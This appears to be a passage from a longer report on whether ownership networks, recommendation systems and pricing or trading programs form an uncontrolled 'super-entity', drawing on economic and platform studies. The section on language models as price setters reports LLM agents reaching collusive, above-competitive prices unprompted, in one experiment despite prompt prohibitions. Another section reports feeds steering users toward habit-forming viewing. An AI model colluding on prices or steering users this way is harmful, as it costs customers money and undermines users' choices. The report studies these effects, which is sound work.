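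The fees suggest that Faust is right about the ordinary case. Suppose a manager holds $10 billion of a company's shares for its clients and charges them 0.05% a year. If better oversight raises the company's value by 1%, the clients gain $100 million, but the manager earns only $50,000 more a year, which is not enough to pay for one analyst. The manager therefore has good reason to adopt general policies on matters such as board elections, which it can apply cheaply to thousands of companies, but little reason to run any of them.

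Those general policies still matter, and a small number of people write them. An in-house team leads BlackRock's voting, and BlackRock held direct stakes in 8,762 companies as early as 2012. On voting, each of the three managers is plausibly a single agent with identifiable people in charge. Treating all three as one agent would require evidence that they decide together. Similar votes are weak evidence of that, because similar funds facing the same questions could reach the same answers independently.

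### Does common ownership soften competition?

Shared owners might weaken competition without giving any orders. Suppose an airline could raise its profit by $10 million by cutting fares, but its rival would lose $14 million. A shareholder who owns only the first airline would want the cut. A fund that owns 7% of both would gain $700,000 from the first airline and lose $980,000 from the second, so it is better off if fares stay high.

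José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested this on American air routes. BlackRock's 2009 purchase of the Barclays fund business was close to an experiment, because it increased the overlap between rival airlines' shareholders more on some routes than on others, for reasons unrelated to air travel. The economists estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3% to 7% on the average route. Glattfelder and Battiston cite this work and a related study of banks, in which common ownership was associated with higher fees and worse rates for depositors.

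Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data and disagreed. The usual index of common ownership combines shareholders' stakes with airlines' market shares, and they found that its link with fares came from the market shares, not the stakes. Because market shares and fares affect each other, the original correlation is weak evidence that shareholders influence fares. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereal, where the big producers also have many shareholders in common. They found that prices fit companies pursuing only their own profit better than companies that also take their rivals' profits into account.

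It is also unclear how a shareholder's interest would reach the people who set fares. One proposal is that index managers fail to push for aggressive competition. Miguel Antón and colleagues found that executives' pay depends less on their company's performance when its shareholders also own its competitors, which would weaken the incentive to undercut a rival. This is the most plausible route because it requires no meetings or instructions. But the evidence on prices is too mixed to say that common ownership has weakened competition in general. If it has, customers would be paying more without anyone having to plan it.

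### Handing votes back to investors

Critics of the three managers have proposed giving the votes to the people whose money they invest. BlackRock began to offer this to some institutional clients in 2022, and Vanguard and State Street have since run programmes that include some individual investors. In most of these programmes, investors pick a ready-made policy instead of voting on thousands of separate proposals. The policy might follow the company's board or stress environmental issues, for example, and the manager uses it to vote their portion of the shares. The manager still decides how to vote for anyone who makes no choice.

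The programmes break up the block of votes only as far as investors use them, and they give some of the managers' power to the firms that write the voting policies. Proxy advisers, who recommend how shareholders should vote, are already a concentrated business. Glattfelder and Battiston report that two of them together covered 59,000 company meetings a year. Even so, the programmes are evidence that identifiable people held this voting power, because the managers could give up part of it by changing their own rules.

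### Companies that own each other

In a 1999 article on corporate personality, the economist Katsuhito Iwai described how a company could become its own owner. The law treats a company both as a person that can own things, such as a factory, and as a thing that shareholders own. If a company could buy a majority of its own shares and vote them, it would have no owner above it and would be only a person. Company law generally prevents this by denying votes to shares that a company holds in itself.

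Two companies, A and B, can get around that rule by each owning 51% of the other. A's board casts the majority of votes at B's meetings and B's board does the same at A's, so the two boards can reappoint each other indefinitely. The outside shareholders, who own the remaining 49% of each company, lose every vote, even though all the profits ultimately belong to them by the same calculation as for the earlier loop. If one person held all the outside shares in A and another held all those in B, each would be entitled to 66% of one company's profits and 34% of the other's, but together they could not elect a single director.

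In *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), the law professor Simon Chesterman argues against legal personality for AI systems partly because a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders. Iwai's pair of companies breaks the link to shareholders, but human directors still sit on both boards and make the decisions. The arrangement therefore gives a few directors power that nobody inside the companies can take away, but the companies do not run themselves.

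Many legislatures have limited or removed the control that companies gain by owning each other's shares. In Delaware, where most large American companies have their legal home, if one company holds a majority of another's votes, the second cannot vote its shares in the first. Under this rule, neither A nor B could vote its 51% stake in the other, and outside shareholders would hold all the remaining votes. British law generally forbids a subsidiary to hold shares in its parent. In Japan, a shareholder loses its votes in a company that holds a quarter or more of the shareholder's own votes. Germany limits the rights of companies that each own more than a quarter of the other, and France forbids a company to own shares in another that holds more than 10% of it.

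All these rules depend on a threshold, and a larger ring can stay below it. If twelve companies each own 5% of every other, eleven friendly shareholders together hold 55% of the votes in each company, though no single holding comes near any of the limits. The network of 2007 contained 2,219 pairs of companies that held shares in each other, and one ring of 286 Taiwanese companies. The companies in the core together also held most of the core's shares, but funds held much of that stake with money that savers can withdraw.

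Japan came closest to Iwai's ring in practice. After the Second World War, its banks and industrial companies bought small stakes in one another, largely to keep out hostile buyers, and their managers became very hard to remove. Such a ring lasts only while its members would rather hold each other's shares than sell them for cash. Japanese banks began selling when they suffered heavy losses in the 1990s, and companies have kept selling since then under pressure from regulators and investors.

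## How recommendation systems shape the behaviour they learn from

Shares give their owner a say over companies, but a company can also influence people directly by choosing what appears on their screens. It does this with a recommendation system, a program that selects and orders posts, videos or search results for each user, mostly by predicting which ones that user will click on, watch or comment on. These programs matter to the super-entity claim because they learn from behaviour that they have partly caused.

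### Once round the loop

Suppose someone opens a video app for the first time. The program estimates how likely she is to finish each of thousands of videos, shows her the twenty with the highest estimates and records which ones she finishes. Overnight the company retrains the program on those records, which cover only the videos the program showed her. If its first estimates for cooking videos were too low, she never sees one, so the records contain no sign that she would enjoy them and the estimates stay low.

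*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which a large short-video platform disturbed this loop. To reduce late-night use, the platform raised the ranking of clips in which celebrities urged viewers to get some rest, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. and only for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, that group used the app 14.75% more late at night than the control group and 2.18% more overall, and its use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

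This probably happened because the program had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. The campaign supplied the missing evidence of their interest, and the program kept recommending similar videos after the reminders ended. If so, a recommendation loop can work against its operator's aim without changing what people like.

### Stable predictions and optimal ones

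Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their simplest example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and it carries over to the video app. Suppose that 60% of a group of users would finish a certain kind of video if the program predicted 50%. Each extra point in the prediction adds 0.2 points to the true figure, because the program gives the videos a better place in the feed. If the program starts at 50% and the company keeps retraining it, the predictions run as follows:

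50% → 60% → 62% → 62.4% → … → 62.5%

At 62.5% the prediction matches the behaviour it produces, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable. The performatively optimal prediction is the one with the smallest error once users have responded to it. Here it is 66.7%, although only 63.3% of users then finish the videos. Predicting too high adds some error, but it also pushes the share who finish further above 50%, the point at which outcomes are hardest to predict. The average squared error falls slightly, from 0.2344 at the stable point to 0.2333.

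The loop gain in this example is 0.2, because each retraining moves the figure a fifth as far as the previous one did. With a gain above 1, the steps would grow until the figure hit its ceiling. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles when people respond weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable prediction has the largest error of any prediction. A company that only retrained its model would stay at that prediction, because its data would come from users responding to the current model.

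### Learning people's tastes or changing them

A platform can earn more from a feed by predicting people's existing tastes more accurately. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, contrast this with steering, in which the platform moves people toward behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. For instance, it could recommend addictive videos or reward creators whose videos are much alike.

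What the program recommends depends on the period over which it maximises viewing. Suppose a user will watch 20 minutes of nature films every evening for as long as the feed offers them. She watches cliffhanger serials for only 15 minutes an evening in the first week, but they are habit-forming, and her evening viewing rises by 3 minutes each week. A program that maximises this week's viewing picks the nature films. One that maximises viewing over ten weeks picks the serials, which average 28.5 minutes an evening over that period. The program doesn't need to represent her habits as something to change, because it only has to compare viewing totals, which are higher when her habits have changed.

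Optimising over a longer horizon can also serve users better, because it penalises clickbait that makes people leave after a month. But viewing time doesn't show whether a user stays because she is glad she came or because she finds it hard to stop.

Unlike retraining on old records, experiments search for habit-forming feeds. If a company gives two versions of its feed to random groups and keeps whichever gets more use after several months, it will keep the serials even if no employee has thought about habits. Hardt and colleagues count such trials as steering because the company chooses based on what people do after the change. They prove that steering can add little to ordinary learning unless the company can change its users' behaviour substantially.

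### Measuring the power to steer

Performative power is their measure of how far that is. For a company with n users,

P = max over f of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the company made change f to its program, and E averages over chance. The sum runs over all users, and the maximum picks out the change that would alter their behaviour most. Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of news a day, and a new ranking would make it 14, 18 and 33. The distances are 4, 2 and 3 minutes, so performative power over news viewing is at least 3 minutes per person. A fall counts as much as a rise because the measure ignores direction.

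Estimating this does not require defining a market or knowing the company's profits, but the result depends on which users, behaviour and possible changes the investigator includes. In theory, competition lowers it, and two companies with perfectly interchangeable services could have none.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the power of search engines with a browser extension that randomly varied the results of each search before the page appeared, taking about 40 milliseconds. The extension left some searches in their normal order, swapped two of the top three results in others, and removed the advertisements and shopping boxes from the rest. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, almost all on Google.

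| What happened to Google's top result | Effect on its clicks |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | Share of clicks fell from 43% to 24% |
| Moved down two places | Share fell by 27 percentage points |
| Moved down one place on a page with advertisements and a shopping box | 66% fewer clicks than in first place on a page without them |

The last row covers only the 3.2% of events where Google would have shown a shopping box anyway. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for a similar practice, after finding that Google had demoted rival price-comparison services while displaying its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

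These figures are lower bounds, because Google could make many changes that the researchers did not try. But the sample was narrow, consisting of 85 people whom the researchers approached personally, and the experiment shows the effect of small changes that users did not notice. Large changes might drive users away. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's own investigation ended after a week because the rearranged results had become so much worse.

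### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the company's product managers a new goal of helping people interact more with friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site but value it more. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave.

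The company turned the goal into a points system. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a substantial comment or reshare for 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Before those multipliers, ten substantial comments in an argument counted as much as 300 likes.

Publishers noticed quickly. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. A post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Other publishers lost readers in the first half of 2018, when traffic fell by 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums.

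Political parties adjusted too. One Polish party told Facebook's researchers that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The simple model of retraining leaves out people like these, who were studying the program while it learned from their audiences.

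Outside data only partly support the parties' account. According to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), an analysis of Polish party pages found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018. However, Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost an election. The other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the political fighting took place elsewhere.

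Facebook's data scientists warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 one of them proposed limiting how far posts spread to people with no connection to the original author. In another internal report, staff compared outrage to fast food, profitable for a while but not worth the long-term harm. Staff then focused on a part of the ranking formula that boosted posts likely to gather comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 the company removed that boost for civic and health information.

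When the team asked to extend the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But according to a memo by the team's leader, Anna Stepanov, he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interactions target. The company did cut the weight of the angry emoji from 5 points to zero by October 2020, and in August 2021 it announced that it was gradually putting less weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

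These documents came from a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, and the newspapers chose which to report. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. It is harder to tell whether the 2018 change made politics angrier than whether people adapted to it. Experiments on feeds address the question about anger more directly than these documents do.

### What experiments on feeds have found

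The first large experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For randomly chosen users, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or showed less content from politically like-minded sources. The feeds changed a great deal, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

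Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for seven weeks, so some people switched the ranking on and others switched it off.

Switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved opinion to the right. Compared with people who kept the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed changed none of these views. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation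 (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than the other).

The asymmetry probably comes from the accounts people follow. X's ranking showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Turning the ranking off does not remove those accounts, so an experiment that only turns it off, as the 2020 studies did, can miss an effect that has already happened.

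The estimated effect of turning the ranking on is 4.7 points, but it is based on about 1,200 people and could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7. These people were also among the 24% of participants who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, so they may have responded differently from most users.

Changing which posts a feed favours can change how people feel about the opposing political party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 election. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and showed more of them to others. A week later, participants whose feeds had these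 posts moved down felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and those shown more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the survey afterwards.

The largest of these trials ran for longer than the others and found smaller effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. One ranking favoured compassionate and reasoned posts, for example, and another added news from reliable outlets. Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable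 effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences online.

Polarisation was one of ten outcomes that Stray and colleagues had committed to testing, and it passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If none of the rankings had any effect and the ten outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed. The result agrees with the earlier one on X, which makes a fluke less likely. The trial also changed only its participants' feeds, and only on desktop, so it could not measure how publishers and politicians would respond if a platform changed its ranking for all users. That response was the main effect that Facebook's staff had described.

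### Who holds the power

Under the definition that Jørgensen and colleagues proposed, a recommendation program may count as an agent, because assuming that it pursues viewing time can predict what it will do when conditions change. The sleep reminders changed those conditions, and the feed responded as that assumption would predict. But the program has no money, hires no lobbyists and cannot choose its own target. When Facebook's data scientists wanted a different formula, they had to persuade Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

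A defender of the super-entity claim can reply that managers can't use this authority in practice, because any manager who gave up engagement would lose too much money. The experiments provide some evidence of how much usage a platform would lose.

| Change to the feed | Effect on use |
|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 interactions target | Time spent fell, but the number of daily users mostly improved |
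| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Use fell |
| Switch from ranked to chronological feed on X, 2023 | Engagement 0.06 standard deviations lower, which could be chance |
| Fewer hostile political posts on X, 2024 | No measurable change |
| Five alternative rankings, 2024–2025 | Minutes per day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.2, X +0.32 |

The evidence from X contradicts the defender's reply. The alternative rankings increased the time people spent there, so the existing ranking did not maximise engagement. A simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) also suggests that the effect of a chronological feed varies, with engagement rising in about a third of the months covered.

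The cost to Facebook looks real. If participants had been spending 15 minutes a day on its desktop site (an invented figure), a loss of 0.37 minutes would be about 2.5%. If revenue fell in proportion on all devices, the company would have given up roughly $2 billion of the $86 billion it took in 2020. A manager would fight hard to avoid that, but it would not endanger the company. Zuckerberg had also accepted a fall in time spent in 2018, when he thought it would help the business later. His refusal in 2020 shows his priorities, and the later changes to political posts show that the company could move in the other direction.

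Competition might make it harder for a smaller platform to absorb such losses. For Facebook, the evidence fits concentration of power better than loss of control, since a few people could change the target but most of those affected could not. Individual users have some influence over their own feeds. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) used test accounts to study TikTok and found that the feed responds to what people watch and what they mark as unwanted. The most effective explicit signal was a "Not Interested" option hidden deep in the app's menus.

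A company can change a system's target without knowing what the new target will do. A former employee, James Barnes, said that Facebook had grown too complex for the company to understand how the 2018 change might backfire. Reversing a change may not reverse its effects either. If X gave every user a chronological feed, people would still be following the activists they had found through the ranked feed.

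## How pricing and trading programs move together without an agreement

Pricing and trading programs react to one another, often within seconds, even when they belong to different owners. Such software is common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in 2015, in which more than a third of the vendors already priced automatically. If pricing programs settle on high prices with no contact between their owners, customers pay as they would under a cartel.

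### Why a seller might not undercut its rival

Suppose two ferry companies sail the same route and set their fares every week. The table shows one company's weekly profit in thousands of dollars.

| | Rival charges the high fare | Rival charges the low fare |
|---|---|---|
| Company charges the high fare | 10 | 2 |
| Company charges the low fare | 13 | 6 |

In any single week, a company earns more by charging the low fare, whatever its rival charges. If the companies competed only once, each would charge the low fare and earn 6. But they compete every week, so both could follow the rule of charging the high fare if their fares matched the week before and the low fare if they differed.

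Suppose each company values next week's profit at 95% of the same profit this week. A company that undercuts the other earns 13 this week and 6 next week, when both charge the low fare. Because the fares then match, both go back up. Over the two weeks, undercutting is worth 13 + 0.95 × 6 = 18.7, while leaving the fare alone is worth 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5, so undercutting earns less. It would earn more only if the company valued next week's profit at less than 75%.

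Many economists use the word "collusion" only for high prices that depend on a rule that punishes undercutting. Two managers who agreed on such a rule would be breaking the law. Calvano and colleagues studied whether two programs could arrive at something similar by trial and error.

### Two programs that learn to price high

They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates, one for each price it could charge in each situation. After every choice it updates one entry:

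new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on the future, 0.95 in the ferry example. If both ferry companies follow the rule, charging the high fare forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200, and undercutting once is worth 199.2. If a program wrongly estimates the value of undercutting at 205 and α is 0.15, one attempt lowers the estimate only to 204.1, and it takes 13 attempts for the estimate to fall below 200. This kind of learning therefore requires a lot of deliberate experimenting. The programs of Calvano and colleagues at first chose prices at random, then did so less and less over time.

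The simulated market had two sellers with similar products that cost 1 to make. One-off competition would put the price at about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices of the previous period. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

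On a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, the programs' gains were between 0.7 and 0.9 across all the learning settings tested. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. When both had settled at 1.78, the other program then cut its own price to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time, and it cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profits. Programs that had no memory, or that gave little weight to future profits, priced close to the competitive level, as the ferry example would lead us to expect. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

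The programs learned very slowly, taking about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, or eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that companies could train programs in simulation first. When they tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination depended on the particular pair. The new pairs then recovered most of the lost gain in less than a tenth of the original time.

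### Do the programs really punish price cuts?

Later work has mostly confirmed the high prices but disputed the explanation for them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeats the experiment, then tests the programs with learning switched off. In 914 of 1,024 pairs, prices returned to the same resting point from any starting position, and a forced price rise set off the same "retaliation" as a forced cut. If that response were a punishment for undercutting, a price rise should not trigger it. On this account, the high prices last because the programs never try the price cuts that would be profitable.

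This could happen in the ferry example if a program's early experiments with the low fare coincided with a low fare from the rival. The program would record poor profits and, once it stopped experimenting, never correct that estimate. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can persist without punishment. It also cites a 2022 finding that programs which learn only from the prices they charge can stay near the monopoly price, while programs that also work out what other prices would have earned compete normally. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes similar results for a different family of programs, which reach high prices when their ability to explore is limited, even though they remember too little to make threats.

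The slow-learning objection therefore has some force. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Q-learning programs which explore enough show no collusion, and that there is no evidence companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Better software might compete harder, but in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), deep-learning programs, which learn from patterns instead of filling in a table one cell at a time, settled at a price of 1.65, about 12% above the competitive price of 1.47.

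Customers pay the same high price whether the programs punish each other's price cuts or have merely stopped trying other prices. The difference matters a great deal in court, because a regulator who searches a program for a punishment rule may find none.

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and the stations' prices are public. No list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed its price and how fast it responded to rivals. Most of these changes happened around the time the software arrived.

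A station might buy the software in response to a change in its local market that also affects its profits, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from its brand headquarters' decisions, which have little to do with local conditions.

Adopting a pricing program raised a station's margin (the gap between its selling price and its costs), but only where it had competitors nearby. The 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors put the rise at 9%. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted and rose by 28% when both did. On a hypothetical margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about 2.2 cents.

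Stations without competitors did not gain from the software, though they should have if its only advantage were better demand forecasts. In two-station markets, the gain depended on both stations having it, which is hard to explain unless competition softened somewhat. It is unclear from the prices how this happened. Two stations with the same supplier might have been running the same program, or separate programs might have learned independently not to compete.

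### Language models as price setters

The objection about speed does not apply to language models. The economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had such models set prices, and they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that the prices depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. One version stressed long-run profit and produced prices that were sometimes higher than a monopolist's. The other mentioned that lower prices sell more units and produced lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Neither version asked for cooperation. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the models' written plans included concerns about starting price wars.

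*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two similar, patient models keep prices high and that differences between the models generally weaken this effect. A difference in size alone does not, possibly because the smaller model follows the larger one's price. Simply instructing the models not to collude pushed prices below the competitive level, to between $1.03 and $1.05, which is close to cost. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites another experiment in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion and only an enforcement mechanism did.

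Even if the instruction always worked, someone would have to write it. A seller who found that its program was earning an unusually high margin would have no reason to add an instruction that removed that margin.

### RealPage and American rents

The best-known legal case about pricing software involves a different mechanism. RealPage, a Texas company, licenses programs that recommend rents to US landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of these programs, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, drew on confidential records from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. Rules called "guardrails" overrode the normal calculation in ways that tended to push rents up. Competing landlords also discussed pricing strategy at RealPage's user meetings.

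The programs in the simulations had separate owners and saw only public prices, while RealPage's clients all signed contracts with one company, which fed their private data into a common model. That arrangement gave prosecutors an agreement to challenge, which American law requires. As *Learning to Charge More* points out, high prices that programs reach without communicating are generally lawful in the United States. The Justice Department also alleged that RealPage and its clients knew what the software was for, and quoted the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships".

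The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled with it in November 2025. Under the settlement, RealPage's software may generally no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. The data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old and must not come from current leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price increases must match the limit on decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. One critic, in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage*, called the deal "a green light" for the practice elsewhere.

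A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). In July the department reached terms with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. Claims against other landlords were still open, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the Willow Bridge deal.

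Renters brought their own lawsuits, and on 15 October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million. The order dismisses only the claims against the landlords who settled, though Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, treats it as the end of the case. The suit against RealPage continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The settling landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* on the settlement's official website. Five attorneys general may still seek fines, as Koenig (2026) reported in *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

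### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can also push prices to levels that none of their owners wanted, and far faster. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4% on worries about Greek debt, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and shares.

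The flash crash began at 2:32 p.m., when a fund manager started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index. The manager could have sold them by hand or in one negotiated block but, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

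High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. They soon sold again, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This inflated the trading volume, which the selling program responded to.

That is a feedback loop. If each contract the program sells changes hands k times in the next minute, it adds k to the volume, and the program sells another 0.09 × k contracts. If k is 5, each contract sold leads to the sale of another 0.45, and the program sells about 1.8 times as fast as it would in response to other people's trading alone. If k were above roughly 11, the loop would sustain itself. Nobody has published the true k, but the economist Pete Kyle concludes in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash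 Crash* that the burst of volume sped up the sale and probably increased its effect on the price. He also thinks the high-frequency traders held positions too small to cause or prevent the crash.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from small price gaps between markets, had been buying E-minis and selling shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, "prices stabilized" and then rose, according to the official account quoted in Drum (2010). The program kept selling until 2:51 as prices rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

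The prices of some individual shares moved even more sharply. Many automated traders had withdrawn, and some orders could be filled only against the token quotes that dealers post at absurdly low or high prices, so a few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The official account found no manipulation, but it was probably incomplete. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, over large E-mini orders he had placed that day without meaning to fill them. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. His orders may have helped push prices down, but they do not explain why the fall reversed after five seconds.

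### What circuit breakers have done since

The regulators first responded by halting trading for five minutes in any share that moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains. In 2013 they replaced this rule with moving price bands and barred shares from trading outside them. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole stock market, so a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes.

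These rules have had two large tests. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall at the opening set off almost 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds, and some traders complained that the halts made it harder to price funds correctly. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, falling prices triggered the market-wide halt on four days, and on one of them, 16 March, the index still closed 12% lower. A pause can bring back buyers who left because prices were moving too fast, but it doesn't change the bad news behind a fall.

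Badly chosen circuit-breaker thresholds can worsen a sell-off. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that ended trading for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before it triggered, the market closed early twice in the first week, and the regulator withdrew the rule.

### Who keeps the gains, and who could stop the programs

Nobody chose the crash, and quite possibly nobody chose the German margins. The super-entity claim requires outcomes that nobody chose, but it also requires something that gathers power, and the evidence for that is thin. The 2010 selling program stopped when it had finished its order. A pricing program's earnings go to the seller, who may spend them on anything. High margins also attract new competitors, and in simulations by Calvano and colleagues, competitors entering and leaving at random cut the profit gain to below 60%. Matching prices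 also don't show that two programs form a single group agent.

RealPage comes closer to accumulation. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's contracts gave it a mass of confidential data that rival software companies could match only by signing similar contracts. More clients would bring in more data, which would attract more clients. This would be an ordinary company's feedback loop, and no one has measured how strong it is. The settlement targets it directly by limiting how the data can be used.

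Whether people can stop these systems depends on how much time they have. In 2010 no one could have stepped in between 2:45:27 and 2:45:28, but the exchange kept control because its staff had decided in advance when trading should pause. The fund manager could also have switched off the selling program, which ran for about 19 minutes.

Pricing programs leave people plenty of time to step in. Any seller can go back to setting prices by hand, and Calvano and colleagues point out that a regulator can demand a program and test it in a simulated market, which was never possible with a human manager. But sellers have little motive to do so because they profit from the high prices, and customers cannot see inside the software. Competition authorities in the United States have little to act on unless they can show an agreement. A legislature could change that by forbidding certain kinds of program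 or making high prices easier to challenge, but it would need a way to tell harmful software from software that merely reacts quickly.

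## How automated decisions in government resist correction

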